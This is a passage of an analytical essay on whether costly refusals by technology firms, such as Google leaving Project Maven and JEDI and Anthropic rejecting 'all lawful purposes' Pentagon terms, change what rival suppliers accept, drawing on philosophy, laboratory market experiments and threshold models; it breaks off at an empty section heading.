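# Do costly refusals by one technology firm change what its rivals accept?

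## What counts as a costly refusal and as an industry floor

Companies that sell computing, software and artificial intelligence to governments sometimes turn business away because they object to what the buyer may do with the product. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage, known as Project Maven, for the US Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon, and the Department of War by the present administration). In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude AI models for every purpose the law permits. Both firms gave something up, and the Pentagon remained free to buy from somebody else.

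The effect of a decision like this depends largely on the other suppliers. They may follow it by holding to stricter terms themselves, accept looser terms than before to win the business, or do what they would have done anyway. In the last case, the refusal changes only which supplier gets paid. Finding out which of these happens requires a working definition of a refusal and a way to tell whether an industry's terms have changed.

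### Four tests for a refusal

A costly refusal is a firm's decision, on stated principle, to decline a sale, a use or a contract term it could have accepted, at a real loss to itself. Four tests follow:

- The firm could have made the sale.
- It declined on a principle that it stated publicly.
- It lost something by declining, such as revenue, a position in a future market or a government's goodwill.
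- The buyer still wanted the product, so there was business left for a rival to pick up.

These tests exclude much of what passes for refusal. A firm that never bids because it has nothing suitable to offer gives up nothing by announcing that it would never sell to an army. A firm that leaves because the margins are thin has made an ordinary commercial decision, even if its press release mentions values. The test of principle considers only what the firm said, because outsiders cannot observe what its executives believed. The tests of ability and loss exclude convenient principles, because a firm that would have walked away for business reasons alone lost nothing by acting on its principle.

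A protest by employees counts as a refusal only if management acts on it. In spring 2026 Google staff objected to a deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's AI models on classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Management kept the deal and told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military (Fortune, 2026). Staff had also protested over Maven, but that time the company gave up the contract.

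### A hard case: Google and JEDI

In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It wanted a single company to provide cloud computing (storage and computing power rented from a provider's data centres) for its classified and unclassified networks. Google had been hoping for some of the work even as it promised to leave Maven, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The ties between Silicon Valley and the military run deep* (2018). Google withdrew from the competition on 8 October.

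In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it could not be assured that the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract fell outside the government certifications it held. The principles dated from June, after the Maven protest. According to Firstpost's summary, they ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

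Aileen Black, who led Google's US government business, gave a fuller account to Federal News Network (2018). She objected to the choice of a single vendor and said Google could have submitted "a very compelling solution for portions of it" if the Pentagon had allowed several. She also linked the single-vendor plan to the AI Principles. Her reasoning was presumably that a sole supplier has to run whatever the customer brings, while one of several can leave the objectionable work to the others. On that reading, the principles applied only to Google's own work, not to the Pentagon's plans.

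Google could perhaps have bid for the JEDI contract, though its bid would probably not have been strong. Federal News Network reported that the contract called for Level 6, a Pentagon security grade that apparently only Amazon had reached. But Microsoft, then at Level 5, went on to win, so lacking Level 6 in October 2018 did not rule a bidder out. The entry requirement was lower. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States*, a later lawsuit over the contract, the appeals court noted that bidders needed a "moderate" authorization when proposals were due, and that Oracle did not have one. Firstpost reported that Google had held a provisional certification at the moderate level since March. Alfred Rivera, a former Pentagon technology official, told Federal News Network that Google had been reluctant to build the separate infrastructure JEDI required, and that its exit would probably not affect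 the competition.

The size of the loss is also easy to exaggerate. A firm that withdraws from a contest gives up the value of the contract multiplied by its chance of winning, minus the cost of preparing the bid. The trade site SiliconANGLE had already described Google in June as unlikely to win, because observers expected the Pentagon to pick Amazon. To use invented odds as an illustration, a one-in-twenty chance at the $10 billion contract would be worth about $500 million in expected revenue over a decade, and a one-in-a-hundred chance about $100 million.

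The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon challenged the award, alleging that the Trump administration had improperly influenced it, and Oracle brought its own legal objections. On 6 July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract and announced a successor open to several vendors. CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* recounts this history. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply the successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (Lopez 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). It covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and Copp and O'Brien (2022) put its value at $9 billion. Four years after withdrawing from JEDI, Google had joined a contract of nearly the same size, on the multi-vendor basis it had asked for.

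JEDI is therefore a borderline case of a costly refusal. Google stated a principle and the Pentagon still wanted a cloud, but it was doubtful that Google could have won the contract, and it lost little by withdrawing. The case is also weak evidence about rivals, because Amazon and Microsoft were expected to bid anyway, and either could have concluded that Google was avoiding a contest it was likely to lose.

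### The floor and the typical terms

The industry floor is the least restrictive set of terms that any capable major supplier accepts from a given buyer. Typical terms are those that most major suppliers accept. People tend to conflate the two when they talk about "industry standards", but either can change without the other.

Suppose companies A, B, C and D all sell camera software to a ministry. The ministry wants to use it to track individuals through crowds, which the country's law permits.

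| Stage | A | B | C | D | Typical terms | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four allow tracking | allows | allows | allows | allows | allow | allows |
| A refuses; B and C copy it | bars | bars | bars | allows | bar | allows |
| D joins them | bars | bars | bars | bars | bar | bars |
| D changes its mind | bars | bars | bars | allows | bar | allows |

When B and C copy A, typical terms tighten but the floor does not move. A journalist could fairly report that most of the industry had turned against tracking, but the ministry still buys from D and tracks people as before, if D's product is good enough and D can handle the whole job. When D joins the others, the floor rises without changing typical terms, and D can lower it again on its own.

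The word "capable" matters here because the set of capable suppliers changes over time. CSIS noted that in July 2021 the Pentagon considered only Amazon and Microsoft able to meet the requirements of JEDI's successor. Seventeen months later it signed four companies. One company's refusal would have left the Pentagon with a single supplier in 2021, but with three competing suppliers by the time it signed.

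The count also has to include every firm able to supply the buyer, with or without a current contract. Otherwise, a change of suppliers can look like a loosening of terms. Suppose A and B bar tracking, C and D allow it, and the ministry drops A and B. All of the ministry's remaining suppliers now allow tracking, although no company has changed its terms.

### Policy, contract and actual supply

A supplier's terms can be found in its published policy, its signed contracts, and what the buyer actually gets to do with the product.

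A usage policy is a supplier's published rules on what customers may do with its product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to design weapons with Claude or to track people without their consent, and it lists battlefield management as a forbidden kind of tracking. Such rules are an ordinary part of selling to the US government. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that when an agency buys software as a commercial product, federal purchasing rules start from the vendor's standard terms, and the agency has to negotiate for anything broader. The Pentagon can also use "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the main purchasing rules in which every term is negotiated. It used these in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

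An "any lawful use" clause, sometimes worded "all lawful purposes", lets the buyer use the product for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write such language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026).

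The clause matters most for legal uses that a supplier would rather not support. A supplier can forbid such uses under a usage policy, but under the clause only the law sets limits, and the government is usually the one interpreting the law when the use arises. A supplier that disagrees can start a dispute, but Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that a ruling may arrive months or years after the use. The floor can also differ between buyers within one government. The General Services Administration, which sets purchasing terms for civilian agencies, drafted a similar clause in March 2026 and dropped it from its June version, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

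Contracts differ from public policy because large customers negotiate. Anthropic's policy allows for government contracts with different restrictions, and the company has described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Someone who read only the public rules would think the company is stricter with those agencies than it is.

Similar contract wording can also be misleading. OpenAI and Google both agreed to lawful-use language with the Pentagon. But OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Their models may therefore behave differently when a user asks for something the supplier dislikes, even though the contracts describe permitted uses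 in similar terms.

Actual supply can differ from both, often because a product reaches the buyer through a middleman. OpenAI's policy banned military use until January 2024, but the Pentagon was reportedly experimenting with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft, which sold them under its own terms of service, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. Dating the change from OpenAI's policy would therefore place it too late. Sometimes even the supplier cannot tell how its products are used, as Microsoft acknowledged of software that customers run on their own servers in its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025).

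Actual supply is the best measure of what a refusal changed in practice, but it is the hardest of the three to observe. Most public evidence concerns policies and the parts of contracts that the parties choose to release.

### What would rivals have accepted otherwise?

The effect of a refusal on an industry's terms is the difference between what rivals accepted and what they would have accepted had the firm said yes. Researchers can observe only what rivals accepted, so any claim that a refusal changed the terms depends partly on a claim about what would have happened without it.

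Comparing a rival's terms before and after a refusal can overstate or understate the refusal's effect. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement allowing "all lawful purposes" within hours of the breakdown between Anthropic and the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, which looks as if OpenAI loosened its terms to take the business. But the Pentagon had already been asking OpenAI for "all lawful uses" before Anthropic's public refusal, as Albergotti (2026) reported on 11 February in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI might have agreed to much the same wording if Anthropic had signed. The comparison can also miss a real effect if a rival's terms hold steady but would have loosened without the refusal.

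Secrecy is one obstacle to doing better. The news outlet The Intercept went to court for the Pentagon's final contracts with AI companies and received a version of OpenAI's agreement that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom refuse a request. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final text. OpenAI says the phrase came from a draft and that it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. In the agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February, the section under the same heading as the disputed passage is entirely blacked out, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The denials cover only that phrase and leave open what, if anything, replaced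 it.

A second obstacle is common causes, events that push every supplier the same way at once. Hegseth's January memorandum applied to all AI vendors, so if several of them loosened their terms in the following months, the order could explain it without any help from Anthropic's refusal. President Trump went further in June 2026, directing agencies to end contracts with companies showing a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's AI policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The January order came before Anthropic's public refusal, but the June order came after it and may partly be a response to it, in which case the refusal indirectly caused some of that order's effect on rivals.

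The last difficulty is that the cases are few and differ from one another. Google stayed out of the JEDI contest. Microsoft cut back an existing customer's access in September 2025, after reports that Israel's military had stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud (eWeek, *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*). Anthropic rejected a contract term when the Pentagon was already using Claude extensively, according to its chief executive (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Other refusals may never have become public, because the firm declined quietly and the buyer had no reason to complain. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent refusals that involved a staff protest or an angry customer.

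| Year | Firm | Buyer | What the firm refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | The Pentagon | Renewal of the Project Maven contract |
| 2018 | Google | The Pentagon | A bid for the JEDI cloud contract |
| 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | US police forces | Sales of facial recognition technology |
| 2025 | Microsoft | Israel's defence ministry | Use of its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians |
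| 2026 | Anthropic | The Pentagon | "All lawful purposes" without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |

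## Project Maven and the argument that someone else will do it

The most common objection to a refusal is that another supplier will make the sale anyway. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both argued that Britain could stop its defence industry from supplying arms but that someone else would then step in, as Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, recount. For a technology firm considering a government contract, this replacement argument has three premises:

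- Another supplier is able to do the work.
- The buyer can switch to that supplier cheaply.
- The other supplier's terms are no stricter than the ones the first firm turned down.

If all of this is true, the buyer gets the same product for the same purpose, and the refusal changes only who gets paid. But each premise can be false. Without a capable substitute, the buyer has to go without the product or accept the first firm's conditions. If switching is difficult, the buyer gets the product late, gets a worse one or pays more. And if every capable rival shares the first firm's objection, nobody will supply the product for the disputed use, and the industry's minimum standard has risen.

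### Glover on making no difference

The standard philosophical treatment is Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover, a British philosopher, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and that the excuse would also cover a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant, since someone will always be willing to do those jobs. Yet he thinks the argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the essay, he accepts that an action with no effect at all is not wrong, but thinks that actions which seem to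 make no difference often do make one.

Glover separates the replacement argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all hundred villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the damage to each villager. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a small part of a targeting system is partly responsible for what the system does. This doesn't refute the replacement argument, because a bandit who stayed at home would save nobody's lunch if another bandit was waiting to take the same beans.

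Another common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone refused. Glover doubts that this helps. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that a fair version of the question has to include the scientist's actual circumstances, such as the equally qualified candidate who will take the job if he declines. The question then has the same answer as asking what the scientist's own refusal would achieve. Ignoring other people's likely behaviour can be dangerous. A country that disarmed alone because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed. Similarly, the Pentagon would struggle if every AI company turned it down, but that gives one company a reason to refuse only if its refusal makes the others more likely to refuse.

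Glover is more hopeful about side effects of this kind. A scientist who turns the job down on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite and spend his time on something useful. Small effects sometimes build on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, each loss of buyers reduces confidence, which drives away more buyers. But the effects depend on who refuses. Glover says it could matter a great deal if somebody like Bertrand Russell broke with the crowd, while an obscure scientist with a large family to feed may influence nobody.

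The replacement argument depends on rivals behaving the same way whether or not a firm refuses, and Glover's best reply is that a refusal may change what they do. Google in 2018 was much closer to Russell's position than to the obscure scientist's, because it was among the best-known AI companies in the world and its competitors were watching.

### Delay, worse quality and higher price

A refusal can also have an effect when rivals do not change their behaviour, because substitutes are rarely perfect. Suppose a firm could have delivered a surveillance system in January for $10 million but refuses, and a rival delivers a less accurate one in July for $12 million. The buyer still gets a system, but it has gone six months without one and has $2 million less to spend on other things.

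Whether delaying a project or raising its price is worth the firm's loss depends on the case. A six-month delay could matter a lot during a war or when a legislature is about to restrict the technology, but it matters much less if the system will run for twenty years. A higher price discourages a buyer with a tight budget, but the Pentagon's budget is large relative to a software contract.

The reply that another supplier would build a worse product is the least reliable of these, because a worse product may do more harm. If software is bad at recognising objects in drone footage, commanders may stop trusting it and order fewer strikes, or they may keep trusting it and strike the wrong people. A firm that objects to drone strikes therefore cannot assume that leaving the work to a less capable supplier would reduce the harm.

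The quality argument can also favour accepting the work. Glover imagines the scientist taking the chemical weapons job and working as slowly as he can without getting fired, which would keep out a more productive researcher. He objects that a person who lies at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. The plan would be even harder for a company, because the customer can test what it receives.

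### Google's contract and the protest

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017. Its analysts had more drone video than they could handle, from a fleet of about 1,100 drones, and the project's first task was to build software to identify objects in the footage for operations against insurgents and terrorists, according to Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. One purpose of the project was to improve the targeting of bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

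Google won its contract that September. The Intercept reported that Google went through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, in an attempt to conceal its role. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the contract was part of an effort by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to break into government cloud computing, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

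Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Google played it down, telling staff it was worth "only" $9 million. But leaked messages showed that senior executives hoped Maven would grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence contracts, as The Intercept later recounted. Google also said the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

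Many employees were not persuaded. They petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". More than 3,000 employees had signed the petition by April and more than 4,000 by the start of June. About a dozen resigned. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that over a thousand academics signed a separate letter of support.

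The petition began from the claim that Google "should not be in the business of war". This claim is about Google's own conduct, so someone who holds it can accept that another company would do the work and still want Google to stay out. Philosophers associate the idea with Bernard Williams, who argued that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, as distinct from what they fail to prevent. Glover discusses it as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's view that a person should refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie prevails. The replacement argument has no force against this position, though it does count against the related hope that leaving Maven would reduce the number of people killed by drones.

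On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Google kept the $9 million contract for the agreed eighteen months but gave up the renewal and a chance at the $250 million a year that its executives had hoped for. The loss is uncertain because the $250 million was an internal expectation, not an offer. Even so, Maven is a clearer case of a costly refusal than JEDI, since Google already had the work and the Pentagon wanted it to continue.

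### The AI Principles

Six days later, Pichai published the principles that Google would cite when it withdrew from JEDI. They committed the company to AI that was socially beneficial, tested for safety and accountable to people, and that did not create or reinforce unfair bias. They also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that broke international norms, anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights, and weapons or other products whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. The wording appears in DatacenterDynamics' account of what became of Maven.

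This was narrower than the policy the petition had asked for. Google said it would keep working with governments and militaries, and later gave cybersecurity, training, health care, and search and rescue as examples. The principles may not even have ruled out Maven. Software that labels vehicles in a video does not injure anyone directly, and Google had insisted all along that this software was not for offensive use. A company that wanted a similar contract could have argued that the software's "principal purpose" was analysis. Castelino doubted at the time that the principles were enough to stop Google from pursuing similar programmes.

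Google's AI principles were nevertheless a public commitment that went beyond the one contract, so rivals could have copied them more easily than any other part of the episode. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, urged Google to support a treaty and to invite Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to do the same. Google kept the weapons pledge until 2025.

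### Who took over the work

The Pentagon had other capable companies to choose from. Other large technology firms had competed for the contract that Google won in September 2017, and more than a hundred companies attended an industry event for Maven a month later. Not all of these companies could have matched Google's image recognition, but the Pentagon needed only a few that came close.

In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told employees by email that another technology company was taking over Google's software work on Project Maven. He did not name the company, but said it would run some of the work on Google Cloud, using basic rented computing power and none of Google's AI services. He also said that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier. Google worked with the Pentagon on the handover, according to The Intercept.

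Three companies were later reported to have taken on Maven work after Google. Palantir, a data analysis company with many military and police customers, was building AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon by December 2019, under the internal name "Tron", according to The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019), which cited Business Insider. Microsoft began Maven-related work in 2019, for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020, for about $20 million. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, found the Microsoft and Amazon contracts in procurement records, which Forbes then reported on.

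Switching contractors also seems to have been fairly easy for the Pentagon. Google gave nine months' notice, kept working in the meantime and then helped with the transition. Stopping in June 2018 might have caused a considerable delay, but Google would have had to break its contract to do so. No public evidence shows that the handover interrupted the project or made the software worse. Microsoft and Amazon together received more than five times the value of Google's contract, but over a longer period and possibly for different work, so the Pentagon did not necessarily pay more for the same work.

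The reports on these contracts mention no restrictions like those Google had adopted. DatacenterDynamics describes Microsoft and Amazon as more open than Google about seeking military business and "arguably more opaque" about their principles. The Pentagon could still buy AI analysis of drone footage from major suppliers, so the industry's minimum standard did not change. Typical terms hardly changed either, because only Google tightened its terms.

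Maven therefore fits the replacement argument well, although the Pentagon might have hired Microsoft and Amazon for it even if Google had stayed. Gray reported that the academics who wrote to Google in 2018 said both companies already had similar contracts. If the Pentagon would have hired them anyway, some of their work did not replace Google's, and the leakage (the share of the withdrawn supply that others made up) cannot be worked out from the contract values alone.

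### What rivals said in autumn 2018

Glover hoped that a prominent refusal would make others more reluctant to do the work. In public, however, the heads of Google's two main cloud competitors defended working with the military. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, warned in autumn 2018 that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their back on the Pentagon. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the people who defend the United States should have access to "the nation's best technology, including from Microsoft".

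These were existing policies. Both companies were established government suppliers competing for JEDI, so they had an obvious reason to reassure the Pentagon. They might have said much the same if Google had renewed its contract. But Google's withdrawal made the reassurance more valuable, because the Pentagon now had cause to wonder whether a technology company would stay with a project its staff disliked. The statements also made it more awkward for either company to withdraw later, as Google had.

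Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel attacked Google for leaving Maven while it worked on a project in China, calling this a "seemingly treasonous" decision to help the Chinese military and not the American one. The Next Web pointed out that the Chinese project was a censored search engine, and that Google was allegedly working on it with the Chinese government, not its military.

This evidence does not show that Google's refusal led rivals to accept looser terms than they otherwise would have, since they were already willing to do the work. It supports the more modest conclusion that the refusal became a selling point for them and did not start the kind of spiral Glover described, at least among the suppliers best placed to replace Google.

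### Maven after Google

Maven grew far beyond the video project that Google left. Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, combines data to help the military make decisions. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that in May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function.

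iGuRu.gr's *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Reuters saw a memo with plans to make Maven a "program of record", a status that brings long-term funding. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that by September more than 100,000 Pentagon personnel were using it. The department's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Other governments are buying it too. Poland signed a contract in November, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

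Google's exit did not stop Maven. It is much harder to tell whether the exit slowed the project, because nobody can observe what Google would have built if it had stayed.

The growth casts doubt on the claim that a refusal changes only who gets paid. The supplier that gets paid also gains experience with the customer, a reputation for reliability and a better chance at the next contract. Palantir has become central to how the US military uses data, and its leaders have few of the reservations that Google's employees had. If Google had stayed, it might now share that role and have some say over the terms. But its staff would presumably have kept objecting as the project moved closer to targeting decisions, and Google might have left later, or stayed and given up its objections.

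### Mice, vaccines and the replacement excuse

Maven shows that a supplier that refuses work can be replaced, but a single case cannot show whether expecting to be replaced makes suppliers more willing to do something they consider wrong. Economists have tested this in the laboratory.

In the best-known experiment, published as *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and cared for every mouse that a participant chose to save, according to the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). Some participants chose between the money and the mouse, while others bargained in pairs, as a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price.

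Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, while 72.2% of sellers in the paired market were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In their reply to a critical letter by Luetge and Rusch, printed in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013), they named three possible mechanisms: traders see that others are willing to trade, they share the guilt with a partner, and in a large market they can tell themselves that somebody else would trade if they did not.

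Only the last of these is the replacement argument, and it cannot explain the paired result, because with one buyer and one seller, either could save the mouse by refusing to trade. The economists Breyer and Weimann (2013) also disputed the general conclusion in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, calling it unfounded and arguing that the results could support the opposite reading.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) raised a more specific objection in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*. They noticed that Falk and Szech's individual participants had decided once, while the traders had ten rounds, so they ran an experiment in Zurich that varied trading and repetition separately. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but doing so cancelled a 60-franc donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table gives the share willing to cancel the donation for 10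 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Paired market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's gap almost exactly. But the market made practically no difference when the number of rounds was the same. The five-point gap after ten rounds was not statistically significant. Part of the effect of repetition arises because the researchers classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round, and ten rounds give a person more chances to accept a low price. When they used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57% in both settings, still well above the single-round figures.

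Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments on what they call the replacement excuse, the use of "if I don't do it, someone else will" to justify a selfish act. In the paper's first version (2017), they reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the act, but that when no norm existed, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so. In 2023 they wrote more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's influence.

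Ziegler and colleagues found a case in which a norm did not help. Trades in their experiment cancelled donations of measles vaccines to UNICEF. In a separate test of the norm, 841 of 1,022 participants rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF. The researchers varied how much each person could trade. Everybody could trade one unit in the first market and three in the second, which was enlarged to match. In both, a trader who held back could still reduce the total traded. In a third market, each trader could supply all of the demand alone, so holding back achieved nothing.

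The researchers measured the share of people who tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. It was 16% in the single-unit market, 32% in the three-unit market, and 83% in the market where any trader could replace any other. Participants in that last market still considered the trades about as inappropriate as people in the other markets did.

Ziegler and colleagues ran the same market with people whose moral preferences were all close to the median, and trade was just as heavy. This suggests that the result was not driven by a few unscrupulous traders, who could now do as much business as they liked. The researchers also showed some participants information from earlier sessions that led them to expect more trading by others, and those participants traded more themselves.

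These findings are in some tension with Bartling and Özdemir's. This may be because norms differ in strength, or because the excuse weakens the norm over time. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, report preliminary evidence for the second explanation from a survey of 2,414 Germans. Respondents chose, for example, between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey with much lower emissions. Some of them read that another passenger might take the flight if they did not. Reading such statements led more people to pick the polluting option, especially for travel and clothing. It also made people think selfish choices were more common and changed how socially acceptable they considered those choices.

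### From laboratory subjects to firms

The market for Maven resembled the one in which Ziegler and colleagues found the most harmful trading. Several large companies could each have done the work, so none of them could expect to stop it by refusing. Uneasy executives could excuse taking part by saying that another company would do the work if theirs didn't, and this was largely true.

The comparison is weakest on the moral norm. In the laboratory, nearly everyone agreed that cancelling a donation for a little money was wrong, but there was no such agreement about Maven. Thousands of Google employees thought the work was wrong, while Bezos and Smith said publicly that refusing it would be the mistake. Someone who thinks arming the US military is a duty does not need an excuse for doing it. On Bartling and Özdemir's account, a clear norm among suppliers might have made the replacement argument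 less persuasive, but in 2018 the suppliers shared no norm against military AI.

The experiments also assume much of what a real firm would need to find out. One trader's unit is as good as another's, and replacement involves no delay or loss of quality. The results therefore show how people behave once they know that someone can replace them, but not whether a particular company is as replaceable as its executives believe. A firm with a technical lead could claim that someone else would do the work even when that is false.

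Firms also decide in groups, which may weaken their restraint. Falk and Szech reported in their reply to the letter that people in groups were more willing to let mice die than people deciding alone, because each member felt less responsible for the outcome. But customers, recruits and staff may encourage restraint by rewarding companies for it.

That reward depends on outsiders knowing what each company does. In a theoretical model by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, competition does not change how morally firms behave. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, argue that this result depends on perfect information about each firm's conduct. If customers have only a general impression of an industry, a scrupulous firm bears the full cost of its scruples but shares the good reputation with all the other firms. Defence contracting is often closer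 to this second case. Google tried to hide its part in Maven behind ECS Federal and faced a revolt once the press exposed it, while Microsoft and Amazon worked on Maven for some time before Poulson found the contracts.

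## When rivals follow: police facial recognition in 2020

After Google left Maven, Amazon and Microsoft defended working with the Pentagon. They reacted differently when IBM announced in June 2020 that it had given up general-purpose facial recognition, software that compares a face in one image with faces in others. Within three days, both companies said they would not supply the technology to American police.

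The sequence looks like imitation, where a rival that would otherwise have kept selling refuses because another firm did. But the firms may instead have been reacting separately to a common cause.

### Granovetter's threshold model

The standard account of how imitation spreads comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It describes people choosing between two options when the costs and benefits of each depend on how many others choose it. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. A supplier that refuses alone may lose customers and anger a government, but these risks usually shrink when other suppliers refuse too. A supplier's threshold is the number of others that must refuse before refusing becomes worthwhile for it.

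In a hypothetical industry of five firms with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all five would refuse. Firm A refuses without waiting for any other firm, which gives B the one refusal it needs. C then has the two it needs, D its three and E its four. If B's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only A would refuse, because B and C would each need two refusals and see only one.

| Industry | A | B | C | D | E | Firms that refuse |
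|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B slightly more reluctant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Willing, but nobody goes first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top two industries are almost identical. Four of the five firms are the same, and the average threshold is 2.0 in one and 2.2 in the other. Yet the minimum standard rises in only one of them. In Granovetter's example of 100 potential rioters, a small change to one person's threshold likewise reduces a riot to one person breaking a window. Inferring what firms care about from how many of them refuse is therefore risky. A single refusal would achieve most in the bottom row, where every firm would refuse if one other did, but none has.

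A public event can change the thresholds. Suppose five firms have thresholds of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. None refuses, because none will go first. Then a scandal makes refusing more attractive and lowers each threshold by one, to 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and all five refuse. Without imitation, only one firm would have refused even after the scandal. Since the scandal and imitation were both necessary for all five to refuse, it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause.

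The model fits suppliers imperfectly. It counts every firm equally, although a refusal by the market leader probably influences rivals more than one by a small competitor. It also assumes that refusing becomes more attractive as others do it. For some suppliers the opposite is true, because each rival that leaves makes the remaining business more valuable. Such a firm may never refuse, however many others do, and if it can serve the buyer by itself, the floor does not change.

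### Four days in June

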